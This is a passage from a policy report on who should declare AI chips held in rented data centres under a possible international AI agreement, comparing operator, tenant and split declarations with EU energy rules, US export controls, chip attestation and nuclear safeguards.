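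Dietrich's account rests on conversations with operators and trade associations and gives no count of refusals, so the share of tenants that withheld data is unknown. But the Commission's later changes also suggest that operators have trouble getting the data. The March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), would let colocation operators go on indefinitely reporting server and storage data for only part of the floor. The draft's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) delete the traffic figures, which the Commission said had caused difficulties for parts of the industry.

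The proposals would make operators much more visible. Under the 2024 regulation, the public sees only national and EU-wide totals. The March draft would give each reporting site a public label showing its name, operator, location, type and size category. The top category starts at 10 megawatts, so sites of 11 and 500 megawatts would be labeled the same size. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection would be exempt, which an arms-control agreement could hardly accept.

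The European Commission adopted its data centre labelling scheme on September 21, according to a technology trade association's statement, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reported that the European Parliament and Council would have two months to respond. In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft, the law firm Linklaters expects the first labels by August 15, 2027. The Commission would then review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider partial auditing of the data.

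Europe has therefore tested a rather weak version of the operator's duty. The EU regulation placed no matching duty on tenants, although Germany's national law divides the duties between the operator and whoever runs the computers. Of the six national laws that existed when Dietrich wrote, only the German and Dutch ones had penalties. A tougher law might work better, but simply ordering operators to declare clearly does not get large tenants to disclose information.

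### Would the operator only repeat what tenants say?

The main objection to making the operator declare is that it may only pass on what its tenants report. Suppose an operator asks each tenant for a chip count, adds up the answers and sends the total to the government. If a tenant lied, the total is wrong, and the operator may not know. The government gets a second signature on the same figures, but gets them later. The European returns give this objection some support.

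Supporters can reply that a lease could require much more than an answer to a letter. The tenant could have to supply an inventory with serial numbers before moving in, update it after every change, keep the purchase papers available and let the operator inspect. Landlords already negotiate such rights when their own money is at stake, as Applied Digital did at Ellendale.

An inspection clause would have to cover the inside of the machines, but inspectors could open a random sample rather than every server. If one server in twenty differed from the tenant's inventory, opening 60 at random would reveal at least one discrepancy about 95% of the time. Tenants would dislike even that, because opening a working server means shutting it down.

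The harder problem is bargaining power. Retail customers usually accept the operator's standard terms, but a cloud giant renting an entire building can strike out a clause it dislikes, as has happened in Europe. If disclosure clauses were left to negotiation, operators would get them most easily from the tenants with the fewest chips. A statute could fix this by making the clause compulsory in every lease, so that a tenant couldn't avoid it by switching to another operator in the same country. The tenant could still go abroad, which is a good reason to put the requirement in the international agreement itself.

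Many existing leases run for ten or fifteen years, so a rule that applied only to new leases would miss the halls that matter most for an opening declaration. Greenberg Traurig recommends terms that allow changes to a lease in response to new laws. The statute would have to override any lease that has no such terms.

With those powers, an operator could check the tenant's inventory against its own records of power, deliveries and visitors before signing the return. The objection would then apply mainly to tenants whose lies were consistent with everything the operator could see.

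### Cost, liability and confidentiality

The burden on operators depends heavily on the threshold. Egan and Heim expected it to be light because only a handful of customers would train models at the scale they had in mind. The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 480 H100-equivalents at Denton's ratio, 30 times the limit of 16 in the draft superintelligence treaty. Under that treaty, operators would have to question a great many retail customers, though they could probably skip those with a single low-power cabinet.

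The cost of customer checks in banking is a poor guide to the cost of checking data center tenants. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but that covers a vast number of accounts and transactions. The early history of the banking rules is more useful. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few institutions complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did customers' efforts to evade it, for example by splitting deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A tenant could similarly spread its chips across several operators' buildings so that no single operator would see the total.

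For penalties on operators, the knowledge standard in export law offers a sensible middle course between always holding the operator liable for a tenant's lie and never doing so. An operator that was always liable would have a strong reason to inspect, but also to turn away small AI companies that it could not afford to check. If it were never liable, it could forward whatever it received. Under the knowledge standard, the operator would be responsible for the facts it controls (the address, the tenants, the power supply), for asking the required questions, and for following up answers that made no sense. If a tenant declared 2,000 H100s in a hall drawing 20 megawatts, about ten times what those chips should need, an operator that passed on the figure without comment would be at fault.

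Morgan Lewis cautions that these standards are relatively untested in export enforcement, and "we had no reason to know" would often be a good defense in a retail hall. Greenberg Traurig suggests an indemnity, under which the tenant covers the operator's losses. That protects the operator only if the tenant can pay. A company set up to hold one batch of chips may not be able to, so the operator would want a guarantee from its parent company.

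Confidentiality may be a harder problem than cost or blame. The EU regulation requires the Commission and governments to keep each site's data confidential, yet the Netherlands legislated for publication and posted the forms it had received. Dietrich reports that operators fear other countries will follow. Chip counts would be more sensitive than energy figures because competitors could use them to estimate how large a model a company could train. Tenants would also have to trust the operator, which may house their rivals or sell competing services. The EU's anonymous channel would not help much, since a declaration has to identify who holds the hardware.

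Dietrich proposes that the companies that run the computers send their server and storage figures straight to the national or EU database, instead of through the operator. They would report under an anonymous identifier linked to each site, and would have to do so if their own equipment exceeded a threshold of perhaps 100 to 250 kilowatts.

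## The case for making the hardware owner or tenant declare

Dietrich's proposal would move the duty to the companies that run the computers, and the argument for it is stronger for AI chips than for energy data. A company that has spent millions of dollars on chips knows what it bought, because it ordered them by model and quantity. It probably also needs their serial numbers to claim warranty repairs. An administrator can also get a current list from the machines. Nvidia's standard management tool shows the model and identifying number of every Nvidia chip in a server, and a large company can run it on thousands of servers at once.

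The tenant also decides when chips arrive, move and leave, so it could update an inventory the same day. It can give a verifier access by unlocking the cage, shutting down a server for inspection or opening a network connection to the chips.

Direct filing would solve two of the problems with an operator's return. The tenant would not have to show its chip count to the landlord, and blame for a false entry would be simpler to assign because nobody would need to argue about what the operator should have noticed. Outsiders can already trace most frontier AI chips to an owning company, so a government should have little trouble doing the same.

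### How a chip can prove its identity

A verifier need not take the tenant's word for all of this. In hardware attestation, a chip proves cryptographically that it is a particular genuine chip. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip returns a report containing that number and a fingerprint of its internal software, signed with the secret key.
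4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply would fail.

The exchange can run over an encrypted connection, so the operator would see only traffic on a cable. The tenant doesn't have to reveal its programs either. Since each chip has a different key, a tenant that listed the same 1,000 chips at two sites would produce the same 1,000 identities twice.

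*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, by Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes attestation as a technology that already exists for AI chips, ordinary processors and network chips. Aarne would like to extend it to whole data centers, so that a company could prove facts about a model's design without revealing the model. That would need further research, precise standards that do not yet exist, and physical security that outsiders can check, such as tamper-evident cameras and access controls. In a colocation building, the operator usually runs the cameras and doors, so even this form of tenant declaration would need some help from the operator.

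A valid reply shows that the chip exists and that somebody can connect to it, but not who owns it, and it gives only a rough idea of where the chip is. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question must have come from within about 100 kilometers. That would be enough to tell whether the chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring halls it is in.

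Attestation also cannot reveal chips that nobody presents for checking. Suppose a tenant has 12,000 chips but declares only 10,000 and connects only those to the verifier. Every response would be valid and every entry in the declaration correct, but 2,000 chips would be missing from it. The manufacturer's sales records would expose the gap if they listed all 12,000 as sold to that tenant. If the tenant had bought the other 2,000 through an intermediary, the verifier would know only that some chips somewhere in the world had not been checked, and some of those would be broken or not yet unpacked.

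Older chips without the necessary keys could not be attested. A government might also distrust certificates from a manufacturer in a rival country. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a tenant's list is correct, but very weak evidence that the list is complete.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export law now puts a related duty on the companies that move or control the chips. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a third country. The US government had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

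The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exemption considerably. The bureau (BIS) runs export controls within the Commerce Department, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it is in force while the public comments on it.

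A company now needs a license to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will give certain customers direct or indirect access to a large amount of computing power. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

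Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the rule works. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. A company cannot avoid it by splitting chips among buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one.

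The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center starts serving the listed customers above the threshold a year after the chips arrived, the change of use requires a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in online shops, are exempt.

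Data centers that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This requirement is the closest the rule comes to an opening declaration, because it covers chips that are already installed and requires somebody to come forward about them. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier deployments were legal, so a company may worry about what it admits by applying.

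A separate part of the rule requires a license for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. It exempts chips for companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if reports are filed, but accounts differ on who must file them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports from the exempt companies, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report. The two accounts agree if a US cloud company ships chips to its own data center in Malaysia. If a distributor ships them, the distributor would have to report under Morrison Foerster's account.

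BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. It may add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List, which bars them from receiving US-controlled goods without a license. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

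The rule is a useful but incomplete precedent for a treaty. The duty begins with a shipment or a change of use. Apart from the 90-day provision, it does not apply to chips that stay where they are and serve the same customers. A tenant with 100,000 chips and no customers from the listed countries would have nothing to license under the remote-access provision, even though the list under the draft superintelligence treaty should include that tenant.

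### How many chips make 12 million

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's main version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations that skip zeros, but the US measure excludes it.) Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips are enough to cross it. They would need 95 of the usual eight-chip servers and draw less than a megawatt at Denton's ratio.

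The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on the model. The original plug-in card version of the H100 is slower, at about 12,100, so it takes 992 of them. The newer B200 rates about 36,000, so 334 are enough. An operator that counted 500 chips through the glass would not know whether its tenant had reached the threshold, but the tenant would.

The threshold is low compared with a modern AI data center. A tenant would cross it by renting about 3% of one full Ellendale hall to Chinese customers. But it is about 47 times the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty. A cluster of 758 H100s would take roughly two years to repeat GPT-4's training.

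The linking provision gives another reason to put the duty on the tenant. Suppose a neocloud has 400 H100s in a building in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Jakarta, and runs them as one cluster for a Chinese customer. Each site has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they reach 12.7 million. Neither landlord could discover the combined total from its own building, but the neocloud must know it because it linked the two sites.

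### A landlord that owns no chips

The rule's opening summary does not mention companies that only rent out the building. This hardly matters for the original shipment, because the license requirement applies to whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, and a landlord normally does none of these.

It is less clear who must get a license when the hardware's use changes later. The rule names the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". "Operator" could mean Core Scientific or CoreWeave, an ambiguity also found in the technical papers on verification. But the words "other party making the transfer" suggest that the owner or operator is covered only when it makes the transfer itself. Under the export regulations, a transfer within a country means a change in the item's use or user. In a colocation building, the tenant makes that change when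 it signs a Chinese customer, and the landlord may never hear about it.

The more natural reading is therefore that the tenant needs a license and a pure landlord does not. The landlord would probably need one if the tenant went bankrupt and the landlord kept the chips and rented them out, because it would then control the hardware and supply the computing.

A pure landlord still has some duties and risks. The rule directs "data centers" to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. If that covers landlords, they would presumably have to check who owns their tenants. General Prohibition Ten, an older provision of the export regulations, also forbids anyone to store, service or finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A landlord that learned of an unlicensed service could not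 safely keep hosting it.

BIS could also cause trouble for a landlord without accusing it of anything. If the "future export restrictions" for ignoring the 90-day deadline applied to an address rather than a company, other tenants in the building might be unable to get new chips. The landlord would then have a good commercial reason to ask its tenants whether they had applied. The rule still leaves the landlord in a secondary role, which is roughly what supporters of a tenant's declaration want.

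### A violator would be declaring itself

The obvious weakness is that a company with something to hide would have to report itself. This is less of a problem for most of the world's chips, because owning an H100 is generally legal and a tenant that bought its chips openly can list them without admitting any wrongdoing. The weakness is serious for smuggled chips and for clusters above a treaty's limit, which verifiers most want to find.

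The usual answer to the risk that tenants will hide chips is to penalize them. Suppose that hiding 758 H100s is worth $13 million a year to a tenant, about what they would earn at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, and that the chance of detection in a given year is 10%. The penalty would have to exceed about $130 million for hiding them to lose money on average. At Denton's capital cost of about $39,000 per H100-equivalent, the hardware is worth at most $30 million. The maximum fine in the bills before Congress is four times the hardware's value, or at most $120 million, which is slightly too low.

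If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty of about $27 million would be enough, and confiscating the chips might come close to that on its own. So better detection would probably do more than bigger fines. Tax authorities have a similar problem with self-reported income, and they handle it partly by collecting separate reports from employers and banks. A tenant's declaration would need a similar check, and the operator's records of occupied space are an obvious candidate.

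Companies also have more reason to declare honestly if doing so can turn out well for them. Under the BIS rule, a company that comes forward within the 90 days may get its license and continue its business. A treaty could likewise accept late entries without penalty for the first few months. But a tenant that expects to lose its chips as soon as it lists them has no reason to declare them during that period.

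### Tenants that exist only on paper

A fine is a weak deterrent for a company with no assets. Somebody who wanted to hide a cluster could register a new company, lease a hall in its name, let the company collapse if inspectors came, and start again under another name. Public registration does not guarantee that a company is what it appears to be. Stan reports that US officials suspect a Singapore company called Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips.

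One remedy is to require each tenant to register with the authority before it receives power. The tenant would name the people who own and control it and obtain a number, and the operator would not switch on a hall or cage without that number. The operator would use its control of the electricity but would not have to count anything. For halls already in use, the law could set a date after which the operator must cut off power to any tenant that has not registered.

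Registration would establish that a tenant exists and who is behind it, but not what it installs afterward. A company could register truthfully as a web-hosting business and install AI chips six months later, within the same power limit. The authority would also need to check the names registered, since a patient violator could find a local director to sign the forms.

Confiscation still works against a shell company because the chips have to be somewhere. It may also give lenders a reason to insist on a proper declaration before they lend against the chips, since they could lose money if a government seized their collateral. That depends on the law allowing seizure despite the lender's claim, and lenders would certainly oppose such a law.

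### Chips that belong to someone else

The hardware's owner and the tenant are often different companies, as with the equipment that CoreWeave leases. A company set up to hold assets for a lender may have no engineers and may not know which hall the chips are in. A leasing firm may have every serial number but only the original delivery address, which may be out of date.

The table compares three ways of writing the duty to declare. "Control" here means the power to install, move and switch off the chips, and to log in to them as an administrator.

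| Arrangement | If the owner must declare | If the tenant must declare | If the company in control must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant bought its own chips | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Financing subsidiary holds title | Subsidiary, perhaps with no staff | Whichever company is on the lease | Company whose engineers run the machines |
| Leasing firm holds title | Leasing firm, which may not know the location | Tenant | Tenant |
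| Tenant lets another company install its own machines | The other company | Tenant, which may not know the count | The other company |

Control gives the best result in every row. It also fits how the BIS rule treats changes of use, since the rule can then apply to a company that had no part in the original purchase. The declaration should still list the legal owner separately, so that a verifier could ask the leasing firm or lender for its own list of serial numbers and compare it with the declaration. That check would be fairly independent, because a lender wants an accurate list of its collateral and gains nothing from a missing chip.

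Control is harder to prove than ownership because two companies may share the administration of a cluster, or a contractor may run it for a fee. A law could require the tenant on the lease to declare all the chips in its space, except those in machines for which another registered company has accepted the duty. A financing company with no operations of its own would then have to name the company that runs the hardware or take responsibility for it.

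### Customers several contracts away

Subleases and resale can put a long chain of companies between the building and the end user. For example, an operator might lease a hall to a neocloud, which rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller then sells the time to a software company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Each company may know only its direct customer, so the neocloud could declare its hardware accurately without knowing that a Chinese-owned company was using it.

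The BIS rule tries to address this by covering "indirect" access and looking through to the customer's ultimate parent. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) takes a similar approach. Among other conditions, the company that finally receives the chips must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. Both rules rely on the company with the chips to find out about the people using them.

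Disclosing ownership helps up to a point. Each contract could require the customer to name its owners and its own customers, and to pass the same requirement down the chain. But Egan and Heim's test sets the ownership threshold at 25%, so five investors with 20% each would all fall below it unless one controlled the company in some other way. A reseller also has a commercial reason to hide its customer list from the neocloud, which might approach those customers directly. The reseller could send the names directly to the authority instead.

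Declarations under a treaty that only covers the number and location of chips can leave out most of this chain. The neocloud can count the 1,000 chips in the hall whether the user is in Shenzhen or Seattle. The end user becomes essential when the rules depend on who is computing, as the BIS rule does, or on what they compute. Under those rules, the authority could start an investigation with the tenant's declaration, but would have to follow the contracts from there.

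## The case for splitting the declaration, with the state answerable

Operators and tenants each know part of what a declaration needs, so a law could require each to declare its own part. The operator would declare the building, its power supply and every company that rents space in it. Each tenant would declare the chips it controls. A national authority would compare the declarations, investigate any mismatch and report the country's hardware to the other states in the agreement. If the report was wrong, those states would hold the government responsible, and the government could punish the company at fault under national law.

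Making the state answerable suits a treaty because a foreign government has no authority over a neocloud in Texas, but it can hold the United States to its treaty obligations. The national authority can also compel answers from both the operator and the tenant and compare them with tax and customs records. And a government that must answer for a tenant's lie has a good reason to pay for enough inspectors.

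### Why two statements are harder to falsify than one

A tenant that files alone only has to keep its own declaration consistent. If the operator files too, a tenant that is hiding chips has to match a declaration it hasn't seen. The operator's list of occupied space would reveal a hall the tenant left out, and its power figures might be far too high for the few storage servers the tenant declared.

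The operator usually has little reason to cover for the tenant. It earns its money from rent and power, so its invoices, loan documents and reports to investors record the space and electricity it sells. To hide a tenant from the authority, it would have to falsify those records too, or leave a contradiction for an auditor to find.

Suppose that one tenant in ten would file a false return and one operator in ten would support it. If tenants and operators paired up at random, the two returns would agree on a lie in only one lease in a hundred. In practice, dishonest tenants would look for dishonest operators, so the figure would be somewhere between one in a hundred and one in ten. (The one-in-ten figures are only for illustration.)

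Comparing the operator's and tenant's returns only tests facts that both know, and operators rarely know the chip count. An honest operator's return could therefore match that of a tenant that declared only 10,000 of its 11,000 chips, so inspectors would still have to count the chips.

### When both returns can be false

Collusion is the obvious way around the check. A tenant that earned millions of dollars a year from hidden chips could afford to pay the operator well. If the penalty were losing the right to run the building, an operator with fifty tenants would be risking its whole business for one of them. The penalty would be less of a deterrent to an operator that already depends on a single tenant, and the largest AI halls are often in single-tenant buildings. The law could make collusion less stable by offering immunity to whichever company reports the other first, as competition authorities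 do with cartels.

If one group owns both the landlord and the tenant, their statements don't provide an independent check on each other. The same problem arises when a cloud company owns its building. Ownership disclosures should reveal most of these cases, and the authority could then get a second statement from someone else, such as the grid company or the chips' seller. An operator that has lent its tenant money, or holds shares in it, is only partly independent.

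The hardest case is a government that is itself hiding chips. Splitting the declaration would not expose it, because the government could order both companies to file matching false returns, and its authority would report that they agreed. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes that its safeguards system once focused mainly on what states declared. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the discovery of its secret weapons program showed that inspectors must also look for what states leave out.

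### One representative for a nuclear site

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in states that adopt it. Under Article 2, states supply the information, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004).

Article 2.a.(iii) is the part closest to colocation. As quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2006), it requires "a general description of each building on a site". The description must include the building's use, and also its contents if the use doesn't make them apparent. Describing a building's use as "colocation hall" reveals very little about what is inside, so a similar clause for data centers would require a list of the equipment.

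Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, ownership is not a reason to leave a building out, and "different operators, owners, companies may exist on one site". IAEA inspectors can ask to enter any building on the site, often with only two hours' notice if they are already there for a routine inspection. A tenant could switch off 95 AI servers in two hours but would struggle to remove them unseen.

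The phrase "each building on a site" covers less than it seems to, because the guidelines define a site's boundary by function. A site includes nearby buildings that provide services essential to its nuclear work and excludes those that contribute nothing to it. A fence does not determine the boundary, and one site may consist of two separate areas.

For data centers, this approach could sensibly treat two linked halls on separate plots as one site. But it could also exclude a bitcoin-mining building like the one at Ellendale, which has enough power for a great many AI chips. An agreement on AI should probably include any building on the campus with enough power, whatever its owner uses it for.

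Somebody also has to gather the information from all these companies. In the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005), each government that has joined the protocol names a "site representative" for each site (France and the United Kingdom, as nuclear-weapon states, had separate protocols). The representative collects the descriptions of the buildings and sends them to the European Commission by April 1 each year. The protocol's deadline for annual updates is May 15, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), so the Commission has about six weeks to check what it receives.

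The site representative is responsible only for collecting and filing the information on time. The companies that run the nuclear installations are responsible for whether it is correct and complete, and the government has that responsibility for buildings that do not involve nuclear material. Someone is therefore responsible even for the claim that a building contains nothing of interest. A declaration of AI hardware would need the same for halls that supposedly contain no AI chips.

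The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced the older regulation in July 2025 and kept this division. It also requires an installation's local management to carry out the duties if a company outside the Community controls the installation. A data center tenant might have no staff in the country, so a law on AI chips would have to require the tenant to appoint a local agent.

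Site representatives are a good model for collecting statements but a weaker one for checking them against each other, because the companies mostly describe different buildings. Euratom makes some comparisons. Each installation files its own technical description, and under the guidelines any inconsistency with the site declaration will lead to questions. The regulation also defines a "shipper/receiver difference", the gap between the quantity of nuclear material the sender states and the quantity the receiver measures, which is fairly close to a two-sided declaration. Chips should be easier to compare than nuclear material, because they are whole items with serial numbers and nobody has to weigh or sample them.

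Euratom also has companies and site representatives file with the Commission, not only with their own governments. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to send a copy of each return to an international body. That would stop a government from quietly editing the returns, but not from ordering companies to lie in them.

### Germany's two kinds of operator

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act comes closer to the situation in a rented building because it distinguishes two kinds of operator (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Steigerung der Energieeffizienz und zur Änderung des Energiedienstleistungsgesetzes*, 2023). A data center operator owns the data center or its colocation space, or has comparable rights to use it. An operator of information technology owns computers in somebody else's data center or has comparable rights over them. The second definition would cover a company like CoreWeave whether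 it bought its chips or leased them.

The law applies to data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kilowatts, and to tenants whose share is at least 50 kilowatts. At Denton's ratio, 50 kilowatts would run about 48 H100-equivalents, so a tenant with a single modern AI rack could fall under the law. The landlord and the tenant must each set up an energy or environmental management system and continuously measure the power and energy use of their main equipment. Since January 2026, data centers of at least 1 megawatt and tenants of at least 500 kilowatts have also needed outside certification or validation of that system, with lower thresholds for public bodies.

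However, only the data center operator has to file a yearly return. The return covers the names of the data center's owner and operator, its postcode, size and energy use, but not a list of tenants or their equipment. The heading of that section mentions tenants, but the text only lets the government create further reporting duties by decree. A transitional clause did require tenants to send information for 2023 by the end of March 2024, but the paragraph it refers to doesn't list what they should send.

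The law lets the tenant check the operator's figures, since an operator must tell each customer how much energy the customer used that year. A chip authority could ask both companies for that number.

There seem to be no public figures on how many tenants have complied. The penalties are small, at most €100,000 for failing to set up a management system and €50,000 for a missing or false return. A tenant renting out 758 H100s at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would earn more than €50,000 in two days.

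In June 2026, the German government proposed changes to the law. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) would oblige tenants to help the data center operator complete its return, presumably because some have not. It would also introduce spot checks of the returns, with four weeks to produce evidence. But it would raise the threshold for data centers to 500 kilowatts and delete the operator's duty to tell customers their energy use.

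*Data centre update* (2026), by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, notes that the bill is meant to cut German rules back to the EU minimum. The bill still keeps tenants as a separate category with their own duties. But a tenant that only helps the operator is not making its own declaration, so the authority would still receive one return per building and have nothing to compare it with.

### The January 2025 export rule

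US export law briefly recognized an even finer division of roles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. It also revised a program that let approved data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

The law firm Kelley Drye explains the revision in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). BIS split the program in two, in recognition that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the chips, provide "logical security" (protection against intruders on the network) and use the computing power. The two authorizations were:

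- **Universal**, for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The holder could build data centers in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.
- **National**, for companies with headquarters anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. The holder could build in specified locations, up to a specified scale.

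Both authorizations required reports to BIS. But each went to one company, which would presumably have had to get some of the facts from the other companies.

An exception in the rule also shows why a declaration needs the operator's list of tenants. It allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP (1,699 H100s) a year to each final recipient. Under it, ten unrelated tenants in the same building could have received almost 17,000 H100s in a year. A list organized by company might not show that all ten were at one address.

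The authorizations have no real track record. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, and BIS announced that same month that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule is still useful as a list of the roles that a declaration form should cover.

### Who declares what, and who checks it

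The table sets out one way to divide the duties. The "company in control" is the one that runs the chips, usually the tenant on the lease.

| Fact | Declaring party | Checking party |
|---|---|---|
| Address, halls and floor area | Operator | Authority, by visiting |
| Power supply and electricity use of each hall | Operator | Grid company for the site; tenant for its own share |
| Company renting each hall or cage, and any empty space | Operator | Tenant, which lists the space it rents |
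| People who own and control the tenant | Tenant | Authority, from company registers |
| Company in control of the chips, if not the tenant | Tenant | The company named, which must confirm |
| Model, number and serial numbers of the chips | Company in control | Authority, by inspecting a sample |
| Legal owner of the chips | Company in control | Owner or lender, from its own list |
| Arrivals and removals | Company in control | Operator, from freight and visitor records |
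| Absence of AI chips | Tenant; operator for empty space | Authority, which answers for the claim |
| Direct customers, if the agreement requires them | Company in control | Authority, by audit |
| National total | Authority | Other states, through inspections |

One company can check a fact without seeing the other's return. For arrivals and removals, the operator would send its freight records to the authority, which would compare them with the tenant's return. That check would be weak at first, because a retail operator such as Equinix has better records of equipment leaving than of equipment arriving. The law would have to require operators to record what comes in.

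Euratom's timetable would suit chips fairly well. When a country joins the EU, companies there have 30 days to report the nuclear material they hold. After that, they generally report each month on what has changed, even if nothing has, and take a full physical inventory every year. Monthly reports would help in data centers where tenants often swap servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls US chip exports, already has experience with declarations that separate a building from what happens inside it. Its *U.S. Additional Protocol Handbook for Sites* provides one form for contact details, another for buildings and others for particular nuclear activities.

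### The burden on companies

Under a split declaration, a building with fifty tenants would produce 51 returns instead of one. Most of the tenants would have no AI chips and could say so in one line. Tenants with only a few chips could be grouped, as Euratom allows for small holders of nuclear material. A government can ask to put these holders under a national authority, which files for all of them but lists each holder's stock separately. The group's total may not exceed one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. A similar cap on chips would prevent somebody from hiding a large cluster as a collection of small holdings.

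The German internet industry association eco objects that the 2026 bill goes beyond EU law by including tenants, and that it covers equipment the EU would not count as a data center. That complaint is reasonable for an energy law, since the operator can measure most of the electricity itself, but it is less persuasive for AI chips, because the operator can't supply a count of its tenants' chips.

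Inspections would burden tenants more than paperwork would, especially if tenants had to shut down servers. Under a prior agreement, the European Commission reimburses nuclear operators for the cost of special services it requests. A chip authority could likewise reimburse tenants for lost computing time.

### Trade secrets

Tenants that file directly can keep their chip counts from their landlords, but the authority would then hold a map of every declared AI cluster in the country, which would be very attractive to spies.

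Nuclear safeguards protect sensitive information in several ways. The Commission's 2006 guidelines keep particularly sensitive design information at the installation under seal. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets a nuclear licensee propose a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process to restrict the IAEA's access to information about it. The NNSA sheet mentions "managed access", which lets a state shield sensitive details while inspectors answer their question.

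A tenant could likewise keep its list of serial numbers under seal in the building. It would send the authority only the totals and a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code calculated from the full text. Changing even one serial number would change the fingerprint, so the tenant couldn't rewrite the list undetected before an inspection. But the authority couldn't search for the same chip at two sites without opening the lists.

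Military sites are harder. The German law exempts the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the Euratom regulation does not apply to French defense installations. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would give a government an easy place to hide chips, so managed access would be a better compromise, if states would accept it.

### When each company blames the other

A split duty can also leave gaps. The operator may say that a hall belongs to its tenant, the tenant may say that it sublet the hall, and the subtenant may say that it only rents computing time. Europe's energy returns have had a similar problem, with some tenants treating providing the data as the operator's job.

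The law can prevent much of this by specifying in advance who answers for each hall. The operator would answer for any space it could not show it had leased out, and the tenant on the lease would answer for the rest until another company confirmed it had taken over. If a tenant went bankrupt and left its chips behind, the operator would have to declare them once it took back the hall.

A receipt number could connect the two returns. When a tenant filed, the authority would issue the tenant a number, which the tenant would pass to the operator without showing it the return. The operator would list a receipt number for every occupied hall or cage. Like a Euratom site representative, the operator would be responsible for making sure the filings arrived on time, and each tenant would be responsible for the contents of its own filing.

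If the returns disagreed, the authority would write to both companies at once. Euratom gives site representatives 15 days to explain an entry, which seems long enough for a data center too. An operator could clear itself by producing accurate records of the space, power and deliveries. If neither company had a good explanation, inspectors would have to visit, and the government would have to tell the other states that the entry was in doubt.

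## What lease records show

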